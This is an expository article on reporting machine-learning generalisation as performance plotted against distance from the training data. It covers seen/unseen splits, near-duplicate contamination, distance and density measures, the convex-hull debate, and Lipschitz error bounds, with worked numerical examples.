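# Reporting generalisation as performance against distance from the training data

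## What the label "unseen" records and what it leaves out

In machine learning, generalisation is how well a model performs on data it did not learn from. Developers fit the model to a training set, a collection of examples with known answers, and then measure its performance on a test set, a second collection that they kept out of the fitting. They usually report one number, such as the share of test items the model gets right, and describe the test items as "unseen". That label covers both a photograph that differs from a training photograph only by a slight shift of colour and a photograph of an animal that appears nowhere in the training set. Developers can instead measure how far each test item lies from the training examples and plot performance against that distance, which gives a performance-distance curve.

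In probability theory, a distribution assigns probabilities to the items that a source of data could produce, and its support is the region where it puts any probability. Suppose a source produces numbers between 0 and 10, all equally likely. The number 7.3 lies in the support even if a training set of a hundred such numbers doesn't include it, while 14 lies outside. The training support is the support of the distribution that the training set was drawn from. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from the examples they have.

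Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, write the quantity that a test should estimate as the generalisation risk:

R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here X is an input and Y its correct answer, both drawn from the distribution the model will encounter in use. f(X) is the model's output, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over that whole distribution. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the error rate. A test score averages over a finite number of test items instead, which works only if those items resemble what the model will receive in use.

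For decades, researchers in natural language processing did little to check how closely their test data resembled their training data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) that the one common requirement was that the two sets differ, which randomly splitting a single dataset satisfied. They reviewed 449 papers and found no real agreement on which kinds of generalisation matter.

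### A robin, a waxwing and a penguin

Suppose a program that names birds in photographs was trained on pictures of British gardens. A new picture of a robin would be unseen, as would one of a penguin or of a waxwing, a winter visitor with four examples in the training set.

The robin is a new item from the same distribution, which is what a random split produces. Even in a random split, some test items are much nearer to the training set than others. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for near copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny photographs with 10,000 test images each. They used a neural network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then judged the closest pairs by eye. In CIFAR-100, 891 test images had a duplicate in the training set, most of them the same camera shot with different processing. A standard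 network, ResNet-110, misclassified 2.9% of these duplicates, compared with 26.1% of the full test set.

When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 rose by about three points, and the ranking of the six networks they tried stayed the same. For CIFAR-10, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports about 800 near-duplicates, compared with the 286 Barz and Denzler had found, but calculates that leaving them out would lower the accuracy of a typical 93% model by only 0.6 points. The near-duplicates therefore inflated these averages only modestly, but they did far more to undermine the idea that the average describes a typical test image.

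The waxwing is a familiar kind of item that was rare in training. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) examined models that learn from images paired with text and that developers test "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples for the task. Many of the tested concepts had occurred in the training data, some very often. Accuracy followed the logarithm of a concept's frequency in that data, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as many examples. The models did significantly worse on concepts that never occurred than on the rest.

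The penguin lies outside the training support because penguins don't appear in pictures of British gardens. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines this case as one where some set of inputs has positive probability at test time and zero probability in training. The paper warns that a deep network's predictions on those inputs can be arbitrarily poor unless its designers build in further knowledge of the problem. It also describes a special case, called out-of-combination, where each part of an input is familiar but the parts have never occurred together.

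A species with no training pictures may be one that the source rarely produces, like the waxwing, or one that it never produces, like the penguin, and we cannot tell which from the training set alone. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) avoids this problem by treating the support as the range that the training points cover. The common term "out-of-distribution" does not separate the two cases, because it means only that the test distribution differs from the training distribution. It applies both to a test set with a few extra waxwings and to one made up entirely of penguins.

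### New to the model in what respect?

Whether an item counts as unseen also depends on the unit the developers held out. *Benchmarking Interaction-Oriented Aerial Mobility Across Heterogeneous Environments* (October 2026) introduces CrossFly, a benchmark of 15,263 simulated drone flights through 23 reconstructed scenes. The drone must follow a written instruction and reach a position from which it could grasp an object. The developers split the data by scene, with 18 scenes for training and 5 that appear only in the test.

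The developers then run two tests. The "unseen" test uses the 5 new scenes. The "seen" test uses the 18 training scenes, but on routes that they kept out of training. Both tests therefore consist of unseen items by the standard of a random split, and the label marks only whether the scene is new.

The distinction between seen and unseen scenes matters. The best agent's success rate fell from 23.5% in seen scenes to 17.3% in unseen ones on indoor routes, from 25.5% to 18.5% on outdoor routes, and from 19.8% to 9.7% on routes that cross between indoors and outdoors. On the crossing routes, the ranking of two other agents also reversed. π0-FAST, a general robot-control model, succeeded more often than OpenFly-Agent, a model for outdoor flight, in seen scenes (15.8% against 13.9%) but less often in unseen ones (3.7% against 7.2%). The paper's error bars are 1.8 points on the seen test and 0.9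 on the unseen, so the gap in seen scenes is doubtful and the gap in unseen scenes looks real.

CrossFly does not measure how much the five new scenes differ from the training scenes. One could be a flat much like a training flat, and another a building unlike any of the 18 training scenes. Both would be labelled "unseen" and included in the same average.

Two other drone benchmarks from this autumn both test models in new places of familiar kinds, but they label those test scenes differently. *AirPlayground* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) has indoor, urban and vegetation scenes in both its 70 training scenes and its 16 test scenes, and calls the test scenes "unseen". *AerialDojo-200K* (2026) splits 42 scenes so that one example of each scene type is on either side, and calls its test scenes "out-of-distribution", although it lets models adapt to a fifth of the tasks in those scenes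 before the test.

Zhang and colleagues also found that one navigation method's median success in unseen scenes rose from 16.8% to 29.4% when they trained it on 70 scenes instead of 5. Some of the gain may come from having more data, and some may come from having training scenes that more closely resemble the test scenes. The test scenes were "unseen" in both cases, so the seen/unseen label cannot separate these explanations.

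The measured distance between "unseen" test items and the training data varies widely. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which studies models that write computer programs, plots the distance from every test item to its nearest training item. This distance is close to zero for two of the held-out test sets and much larger for others. *Watch and Learn* (2026) checks image benchmarks on a scale where 0% means visually indistinguishable from a training source and 100% means as distant as everyday photographs. Most of the benchmarks were between 70% and 170%. One family of tasks was at 8%, with 93% of its images nearly identical to some training image, and the researchers dropped it from the evaluation.

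The same ambiguity about the unit also appears in work unrelated to drones. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024), which describes a system for grading exam answers, uses one test set of unseen questions and a much smaller one of unseen courses. A new question from a familiar course is a milder test than a question from a course the system has never graded. *ColdDDI* (2026), on predicting whether two drugs interact, keeps the training set fixed and tests separately on unseen pairs in which both drugs, only one, or neither appeared in training. The first group is Netanyahu and colleagues' out-of-combination case, but the label "unseen pairs" alone could refer to any of the three.

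The unseen unit can also be a category, a period or an institution. *Not All Splits Are Equal* (2025) held out whole object categories and found that performance was lower on those that overlapped less in meaning with the training categories. *Saga* (2026), a model of cancer patients' medical histories, was tested separately on a later period and on new medical centres. Its three main measures were between 0.026 and 0.030 lower in the new centres than in internal testing.

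### Two models with the same average

An invented example shows what a single score can leave out. Suppose a test set contains items near the training data, at a middle distance and far away, and two models score as follows.

| | Near | Middle | Far | Average on a test set mixed 50/25/25 | Average in use, mixed 10/20/70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 30% | 72.5% | 44.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 60% | 72.5% | 64.0% |

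Half of the test items are near the training data, a quarter are at a middling distance and a quarter are far away. Model A's average is 0.50 × 95 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 72.5. Model B's is 0.50 × 80 + 0.25 × 70 + 0.25 × 60, which is also 72.5. A reader who sees only the score on "unseen" data has no reason to prefer either model.

Now suppose that users bring the models mostly unfamiliar cases: 10% near, 20% middling and 70% far. This is the deployment mix, the distribution of distances among the items a model receives in use. Each model's accuracy at each distance is unchanged, but model A now averages 9.5 + 14 + 21 = 44.5%, and model B averages 8 + 14 + 42 = 64%.

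Many different curves can have the same average. Model A drops by 65 points from near to far and model B by 20, but their shared average of 72.5 doesn't show that difference. The average also depends partly on the mix of items in the test set. Model A scores 15 points higher than model B on near items and 30 points lower on far ones, so it comes out ahead only when near items are more than twice as common as far ones. The test set above has exactly twice as many, so the models tie. On a test set mixed 80/10/10, model A would win by 86% to 77%, and a benchmark's designers could create such a mix unintentionally by collecting more of whatever was easy to find.

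An overall result on unseen data can hide both good and poor performance. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) took models that predict death after a heart-valve procedure and tested them on patients from outside the development data, grouped by similarity to that data. In several settings, the overall result looked poor although the models did as well on some groups as in internal testing. In others, the overall result looked acceptable but hid clinically relevant failures in particular groups. Rankings can also change, as they did in CrossFly. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of training methods for a language model changed as test problems moved further from the training problems.

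### When two groups are enough

There is still a good case for the two-way split. It needs only a record of which scene, patient or drug each item came from, so anyone can check, for example, whether a flight took place in one of 18 listed scenes. It also doesn't require choosing a representation, the description of items used to compute distance. That choice is a source of dispute, and the two counts of near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, 286 and about 800, came from people applying different rules to the same images.

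The best argument for the label "unseen" is that some decisions are binary. A hospital thinking of buying a system to read chest X-rays wants to know how well it works at a hospital it was not trained on. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on X-rays from one American centre and tested it on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. On the findings that each outside dataset shared with the training centre, the score fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. They attribute the rise to cleaner labels in the Hanoi data.

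The more useful result for a buyer is that the share of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs) that the network caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford with the training centre's cut-offs, the scores above which the system raises a flag. A plain test at the new site can detect this drop without any measure of distance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, who otherwise argue for grading patients by similarity, agree that when the model will run at the new hospital, the ordinary external test comes first and the breakdown by similarity comes afterwards to explain the result.

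Drug discovery involves the same kind of decision, because a chemist starting work on a protein with no recorded drug interactions needs to know how well a model performs on proteins absent from its training data. *Drug-Target Interaction Prediction via Hierarchical Sequential Cross-Attention* (2026) tests this by holding out 20% of the proteins and all their interactions, and separately does the same for drugs. *Drug-Target Interaction/Affinity Prediction* (2025) lists the field's standard names for these splits: warm when both drug and protein may have appeared in training, cold drug or cold target when only that one is new, and cold when both are new.

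All of this depends on holding out the right unit. Baygin and colleagues defend even a single split of the data if the test set is separated by the unit that will be new in use, contains enough cases and stays untouched during development. They count 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people as 30 independent cases for any claim about new people. By that standard, CrossFly's unseen test has only 5 cases, although it contains thousands of video frames.

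A two-way result is also hard to apply elsewhere. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs across several X-ray collections and found that the drop in performance on outside data depended more on which two collections were involved than on the design. Stanford's result therefore applies only to Stanford, and a third hospital that wants to predict its own result from Stanford's and Hanoi's would have to know which of the two it resembles more, and in what respects.

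## Defining distance from the training data

To judge whether a hospital resembles Stanford or Hanoi, researchers must first decide whether to compare the X-ray machines, the patients, or the images themselves. This decision determines the representation. They must then choose how to compute the distance between two items in that representation, and how to turn a test item's distances to all the training examples into a single number. Changing any of these choices can affect which test items count as far away.

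### Comparing two items

The simplest representation is a list of measurements. If every item is a list of p numbers, the usual distance is the straight-line or Euclidean one:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₚ − bₚ)²]

Molecules and proteins don't come as lists of measurements, so chemists and biologists have their own descriptions. Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a long row of yes/no entries that each record whether the molecule contains a certain fragment. The Tanimoto similarity of two fingerprints is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that at least one of them has:

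T(A, B) = c / (a + b − c)

Here a and b count the "yes" entries in each fingerprint, and c counts the entries that are "yes" in both. If one molecule has 40, the other has 50 and they share 30, then T = 30/60 = 0.5. T ranges from 0 to 1, and 1 − T serves as a distance. T is 1 when the fingerprints match, which can happen with two different molecules if they contain the same fragments in a different arrangement.

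Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain. To compare two proteins, software lines up the strings and inserts gaps where one has letters that the other lacks. Sequence identity is the share of aligned positions where the letters match, but programs differ in the length they divide by. If 90 positions match in an alignment 120 positions long, dividing by the alignment length gives an identity of 75%. Some programs instead divide by the length of the shorter protein, and if that is 100 letters, the identity is 90%. With a cut-off of 80%, the pair would count as similar only under the second convention.

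For images and text, researchers mostly use embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input at one of its internal layers. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and |u| is the length of u. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, although the points are 5 units apart. If researchers first scale every embedding to length 1, both measures rank pairs in the same order, because d² = 2(1 − cos). A cosine of 0.95 then corresponds to a distance of about 0.32.

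In experiments with artificial data, researchers can count how many attributes a test item shares with the training items instead of measuring a distance. This gives a few ordered levels rather than a continuous scale.

### From one item to a whole training set

The most common rule keeps only the distance to the closest training example. For a test item x and training examples x₁ to xₙ:

d_min(x) = the smallest of d(x, x₁), …, d(x, xₙ)

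Another rule averages over the k closest examples, where x₍₁₎ is the closest, x₍₂₎ the next, and so on:

d_k(x) = [d(x, x₍₁₎) + … + d(x, x₍k₎)] / k

Distance to the nearest training point and mean distance to the k nearest training points can rank the same test items differently. Suppose the training points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the test items are P at 4 and Q at 10.5. P is 1 unit from its nearest training point and Q is 0.5 units from its nearest, so Q is closer to the training data by the first measure. With k = 3, P's distances are 1, 2 and 3 (mean 2) and Q's are 0.5, 7.5 and 8.5 (mean 5.5), so P is closer by the second.

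Q is like a second photograph of a bird that appears once in the training set. If one correctly labelled picture is enough for the model to recognise the bird, the nearest-neighbour rule gives the better ranking. If the model needs several pictures, or if some labels are wrong, the mean distance to several neighbours is safer.

Mahalanobis distance uses the training set's centre and spread in place of its individual points:

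M(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

μ is the mean of the training examples, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The inverse of Σ makes a step count for more in a direction where the training data vary little. With a single feature, M is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean.

On the line above, the mean is 3.2 and the standard deviation is 3.54. Suppose we add a test item R at 6.5, in the middle of the gap. R has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.93, while the training point at 10 has a distance of 1.92. A single mean and spread therefore make an item in an empty region look more typical than a training example. One remedy is to fit a separate centre and spread to each class of training items. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) reviews some methods that do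 this.

Kernel density estimation places a small bump K of width h on every training point and adds up their heights at x:

p(x) = [K_h(x − x₁) + … + K_h(x − xₙ)] / n

A low density means x is far from the training data. The density depends heavily on the width of the bell-shaped bumps, as the table shows for widths 1 and 2.

| Test item | Nearest neighbour | Mean of 3 nearest | Mahalanobis | Density, h = 1 | Density, h = 2 |
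|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, at 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.23 | 0.060 | 0.078 |
| Q, at 10.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.06 | 0.070 | 0.039 |
| R, at 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 0.0004 | 0.022 |

Q lies in a slightly denser region than P when the bumps are narrow, but P's region is twice as dense as Q's when they are wide. R is the farthest item from the training data under the nearest-neighbour rule and both densities, but it is nearer than Q under the other two rules.

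The amount of computation required also affects the choice of method. According to Pasarkar and Dieng, nearest-neighbour methods make no explicit assumption about the shape of the data but have to search the training set for every test item. Mahalanobis methods avoid that search, but the computation they require grows with the square of the number of features.

Pasarkar and Dieng's score measures how much a test item would add to the diversity of the training set. They fill a table with the pairwise cosine similarities of all N training items, each divided by N, and compute diversity as 1 divided by the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if all the items are identical and N if they have nothing in common. On image benchmarks, the score performed as well with 1% of the training data as with all of it. However, the test measured only how well the score distinguishes images in a familiar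 dataset from images in other datasets, and a score can do that well but still order the items within each group poorly.

### Why the convex hull is no substitute

A simpler approach would be to ask whether a test item lies inside the convex hull of the training points, which is the region they enclose. The hull contains every weighted average of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many researchers say that a model interpolates when the test item lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside.

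On the line above, the hull runs from 0 to 10, so it includes R, which lies in a gap 7 units wide, and excludes Q, which is only half a unit from a training example.

With many features, almost everything is outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. The critical number of training points is

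N = 2^(d/2) / d

As the number of dimensions d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training set approaches 1 if the set has more than 2^(d/2)/d points and 0 if it has fewer. This result is a limit, so the formula is only a rough guide for any particular d. It gives 51 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100, and even a tiny CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions.

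*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in high dimensions, nearly all of a shape's volume is close to its boundary. The outer 5% of a disc's radius contains about 10% of its area, but in a 100-dimensional ball it contains 99.4% of the volume. A new point is therefore almost certain to lie near the surface. Few training points lie further out in the same direction, and without such points, no weighted average of the training data can equal the new point.

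This can also apply to data that vary in only a few ways, as real images may. Balestriero and colleagues tested an artificial curve that bends through many dimensions but has a single degree of freedom. The number of training points needed still grew exponentially, because it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a bending curve can fill a large one.

They then tested embeddings of real images. From the 512 numbers that a trained ResNet-18 network computes for each image, they picked some at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For CIFAR the share was 92% with 10 numbers, 21% with 20 and 0% with 30. For ImageNet, with a million training images, it was 90%, 26% and 1%. With all 512 numbers, essentially every test image would fall outside the hull, including those that differ only slightly from a training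 image, so the hull test can't sort test images by how familiar they are.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the claim that networks always extrapolate. He studied the last hidden layer of small image classifiers, which has 128 units, and trained a second network to compress its activity to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct it. Four or eight numbers were enough for the classifier to work as well as before. In a space that small, almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

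Balestriero and colleagues had warned about compressed spaces. They took the corners of a many-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the hull of the others, and plotted them using eight popular methods for showing complex data in two dimensions. Many of the corners looked enclosed in the plots. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression has to preserve what the classifier needs, which is a stricter requirement than producing a readable plot, but meeting that requirement doesn't show that the hull in the compressed space is the right one.

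Whether networks interpolate therefore depends on the space in which the hull is drawn. Bonnasse-Gahot later tested whether hull membership predicted correct classification after accounting for distance to the nearest training image. He could do this with 16 numbers because about half the test images were then inside the hull and half outside. Distance made the main contribution, and the effect of hull membership was unreliable across the datasets and network types. The exception was a group of simple networks that performed poorly on CIFAR-10, where some of the distance measures also failed to follow the pattern. He disagrees with Balestriero and colleagues about interpolation but agrees that hull membership is a poor guide to performance.

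Distances have a milder version of the same problem. For two random points whose d features are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/d) times its average. That ratio is 100% for 2 features and 6% for 512, so in high dimensions all points are nearly the same distance apart. The features of real embeddings aren't independent, which weakens the effect. Because of this effect, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, tried both the full embeddings of their language models and versions compressed to 10, 50 or 200 dimensions.

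### The dissimilarity index

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a complete recipe for models that make environmental maps. Such a model learns from places where someone has taken a measurement, such as a soil sample, and then predicts the value everywhere else from features like rainfall and temperature. The recipe has four steps:

1. Put the features on a common scale. From each value, subtract the feature's training mean, and divide the result by its training standard deviation. Otherwise rainfall in millimetres would swamp temperature in degrees.
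2. Multiply each feature by its importance in the trained model. Meyer and Pebesma use random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and measure importance by how much the squared error rises when they shuffle the feature's values.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new location to every training point and keep the smallest, d_min.
4. Divide it by d̄, the average distance between pairs of training points.

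DI(x) = d_min(x) / d̄

In their worked example, the new location is 114.05 units from the nearest training point and the average distance between training points is 124.1, so the index is 114.05/124.1 = 0.92. An index of 0 means that the new location has exactly the same features as some training point. An index above 1 means that it is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

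The division removes the units, which helps when comparing models, but it makes the index depend on how spread out the training data are. On the line with training points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average pair is 4.4 units apart and P's index is 1/4.4 = 0.23. Without the point at 10, the average falls to 1.67 and P's index rises to 0.60, although P's nearest neighbour has not changed. A single outlier in the training data can therefore make every test item look more familiar.

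Meyer and Pebesma also use cross-validation to set a limit on the index. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts, called folds, and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. For every training point, Meyer and Pebesma compute the index relative to points in other folds. They discard outliers and take the highest remaining value as the limit. Locations with an index below this limit form the model's "area of applicability". Cross-validation measures the model's error only at distances up to about that limit, so it provides no evidence about locations further away.

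They tested the method on simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere. In their main example, a model trained on 50 locations had a root-mean-square error of 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.44 outside it. The correlation between the index and the size of the error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weighting.

This was a favourable test, because the simulated values depended on climate alone. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the index and the error where the features predict the outcome poorly, because lack of coverage is then no longer the main source of error. The link was already weaker across their wider set of 972 simulations, where an error estimate based on the index explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true error inside the area of applicability. The index is therefore better at marking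 where a model's stated accuracy stops applying than at estimating how error varies where it does apply.

In the preprint of the same paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) listed several weaknesses. They had no formal statistical argument for the weights. Replacing a feature with its logarithm doesn't affect a random forest, which only uses the order of the values, but it changes every distance. The nearest-neighbour rule also gives the same result whether a location is near one isolated training point or surrounded by many at the same distance.

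*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes how their software now partly addresses this last problem with a second measure, the number of training points within the limit. This count restores some of the information that the nearest-neighbour rule discards. If the limit on the line above were 2.5 units, P would have two training points in range and Q only one.

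### Distances between whole datasets

Some measures compare an entire test set with an entire training set. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function k, called a kernel:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are random items from the training distribution, y and y′ are random items from the test distribution, and E is an average. If the two distributions are the same, the three terms cancel. If k is the dot product, MMD reduces to the distance between the centroids (average points) of the two sets.

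The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which one would have to move the training items to turn them into the test items. For two sets of n items each, it is the smallest possible value of

[d(x₁, y₁) + … + d(xₙ, yₙ)] / n

over all the ways of pairing the training items with the test items.

The centroid distance is cruder than the Wasserstein distance. If the training items are at 0 and 10 and both test items are at 5, the centroid distance is 0, while the Wasserstein distance is 5.

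Even the Wasserstein distance does not show how close individual test items are to the training data. Suppose the training set has two items, both at 0. A test set with two items at 5 and a test set with one item at 0 and one at 10 are both at a Wasserstein distance of 5 from the training set, but only the second contains a copy of a training item.

A dataset-level distance gives one point on a performance-distance curve for each test set. It suits graded splits, where researchers retrain the model for each division of the data and get a score for each. To draw a curve from a single test set, they need a distance for every item.

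### Fixing the ends of the scale

A raw distance between embeddings, such as 0.45, means little by itself. One way to interpret it is to divide it by the average distance within the training data, as Meyer and Pebesma do. *Watch and Learn* instead compares it with two known cases.

The researchers had fine-tuned models that read both images and text on five sources of artificial puzzles, and they wanted to know whether their test images were new. They embedded every image with SigLIP, a separate image encoder that they left unchanged, and scaled each embedding to length 1. For each training source they set a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the distance between the source's centroid and the centroid of a held-out part of the same source, which shows how far apart two samples from one source are. The ceiling is the distance from the source to COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

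The simplest such scale is linear:

calibrated distance = (distance − floor) / (ceiling − floor) × 100%

Suppose the floor is 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.60. A benchmark at a distance of 0.45 is then at 70%, one at 0.95 is at 170%, and one at 0.14 is at 8%. These raw distances are invented, but the percentages come from the paper. Most benchmarks were between 70% and 170%, and the researchers dropped two tasks at 8%, CLEVR-Color and VL-CLEVR. Both tasks use computer-drawn scenes of simple solid objects, as did one of the training sources.

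The floor is the more useful of the two anchors because every dataset has one and it always marks the distance that chance alone produces. The ceiling depends on what the training data is compared with. Photographs are far from drawings of polygons but would be close to a training set of holiday pictures, so 100% in *Watch and Learn* isn't comparable with 100% on a scale built around another training set.

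The scale also relies on centroids, so a benchmark that mixes near copies with very unusual images can have a centroid at a moderate distance. The researchers' separate count of near copies in the CLEVR tasks avoids this problem because it checks each image for a cosine similarity above 0.95 with any training image. Both measures cover only the 23,578 puzzles used for fine-tuning, not the far larger collections of images the models had already learned from.

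### Whose representation to use

Researchers can take the representation from the model under test or from an independent encoder such as SigLIP, or they can use knowledge of the field to choose one, such as fingerprints or climate variables.

One reason to measure distance using the model's own embeddings is that its answers depend on them. A classifier's last step uses only the embedding, so two inputs with the same embedding always get the same answer. The main objection is that when the model fails to tell two inputs apart, the failure affects both its answer and the measured distance. Suppose the program that names garden birds has learned to recognise magpies by their black and white colouring and gives a penguin nearly the same embedding as a magpie. The penguin's measured distance from the training data is then close to zero, and the program calls it a magpie. On the performance-distance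 curve, this appears as an error on a familiar item, although the program has never been trained on a penguin.

A second problem is that each model has its own embeddings, so the same test item can be near the training data for one model and far from it for another. Plotting each model's performance against its own distances therefore doesn't show which model performs better on unfamiliar items.

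An independent encoder gives all models the same axis and doesn't share the tested model's mistakes, but it may not capture what matters for the task. SigLIP compares how images look, while the puzzles in *Watch and Learn* test whether a model can work out a hidden rule. When training sources were left out one at a time, only removing arithmetic puzzles drawn on triangles caused a clear loss under ordinary fine-tuning. It lowered the test average by 10.2 points. These puzzles look nothing like the test images, but one of the test tasks also involves working out an arithmetical rule. The test set was therefore probably closer to the training data in its rules than in its appearance, and SigLIP measured only the distance in appearance.

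Representations from the field are the easiest to inspect, since a chemist can look up which fragments two molecules share. They can still miss important differences, because a small change to a molecule sometimes changes its effect completely. If researchers try several similarity functions and keep the one that gives the smoothest fall in performance, that fall is weaker evidence that distance matters, because they selected for it.

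Meyer and Pebesma's index combines two of these approaches by taking its features from knowledge of the field and their weights from the model. The rise in correlation from 0.62 to 0.71 suggests that the weights help, at least in that one example. But if the model wrongly ignores a feature, that feature gets little weight, and places that differ from the training data only in that feature are measured as close to it.

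Züfle and colleagues tested how well distances in one model's space apply to other models. They used four language models and two collections of about 20,000 social media posts each, labelled for hate speech. They fine-tuned a model to detect hate speech and used its last hidden layer to group the posts into clusters. In the harsher of their two methods, they set aside a group of neighbouring clusters, about a tenth of the posts, as a test set with the same mix of labels as the training set. They then trained fresh models on the remaining posts.

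On posts from Reddit, the models' F1-score for hate speech fell from about 82% on a random split to mostly between 0 and 25%. The F1-score combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. On the other collection, HateXplain, scores fell by about 36 points, to the level of guessing or below. The HateXplain models still did about as well on a separate random sample as models with ordinary training, so their training posts were enough to learn the task.

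A split built from one model's hidden space was also hard for the other three models, although slightly less so than for the model it came from. This suggests that the models' hidden spaces have something in common and that researchers can use one split to compare several models. However, the evidence is narrow because, as Züfle and colleagues acknowledge, the four models have similar structures and training data. All are versions of BERT, an early language model, or close relatives of it.

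The drop may also have causes other than distance. The hidden space came from a model that had been fine-tuned on the labels, and Züfle and colleagues found that splits were much less challenging without this step. A map of one split shows the test posts in a pocket between the regions for hateful and harmless posts. Many of these test posts may be borderline cases that are hard to label however close they are to the training data, in which case difficulty would be confounded with distance. Testing models on the same posts after training them on similar ones would help to separate the two explanations.

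Simpler measures of distance, such as one based on shared words, didn't reliably identify the hard splits. On HateXplain, the drop was smaller when the training and test posts shared more words (correlation −0.51). On Reddit, word overlap had no significant correlation with the drop.

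## What theory predicts about error and distance

Researchers usually expect error to rise with the distance they have chosen. The simplest argument for this assumes that similar inputs have similar correct answers, and it gives an upper limit on the error at each distance.

### A ceiling on the error

Mathematicians call a function Lipschitz if some constant L limits how fast it changes, so that moving the input by one unit never moves the output by more than L. Let f be the model and g the true function, and suppose f changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance and g by at most L₂. Take a test item x whose nearest training example x′ is at distance d, and let e be the model's error at x′. The error at x can't exceed the sum of three gaps:

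|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − g(x′)| + |g(x′) − g(x)|

The gap between the model's two outputs is at most L₁d, the gap at the training example is e, and the gap between the two true values is at most L₂d. Therefore

error at distance d ≤ e + (L₁ + L₂)d

With e = 0.1, L₁ = 2, L₂ = 1 and d = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.7. Doubling the distance to d = 0.4 raises the ceiling to 1.3.

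The error reaches 0.7 only if the model and the truth move apart as fast as they can, which would mean the model starts 0.1 above the truth and rises by 0.4 while the truth falls by 0.2. If both rise by 0.2 instead, the error stays at 0.1. The bound therefore permits a flat performance-distance curve, or even one where distant items have lower errors than near ones.

The same argument works from any training example, and the nearest one doesn't always give the lowest ceiling. If the model is off by 0.5 at the nearest example, 0.2 away, the ceiling is 1.1. If the model is exactly right at another example 0.3 away, that example gives a ceiling of 0.9.

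Smoothness alone can't guarantee an error below L₂d, however good the model is. Suppose every training example has the value 0 and L₂ = 1. The true function might equal the distance to the nearest training example everywhere, or minus that distance. Both functions fit the training data, and neither changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. At d = 0.2 their values are 0.2 and −0.2, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.2 for one of them. Without further knowledge of the problem, we must allow for an error that grows with distance, even if the actual error doesn't.

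For a classifier, the correct answer jumps at the boundary between two classes, so no finite L₂ exists. We can still calculate a distance from each training example within which the model's label can't change. If the model's score at a training example is 0.4 above the cut-off and L₁ = 2, the score can't cross the cut-off within a distance of 0.2. Every item in that range gets the same label as the training example, which is correct if the item's true class is also the same.

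The argument also fails if items with different answers have the same representation. Two molecules with identical fingerprints are at distance 0, and if only one of them is toxic, no value of L₂ can account for the difference.

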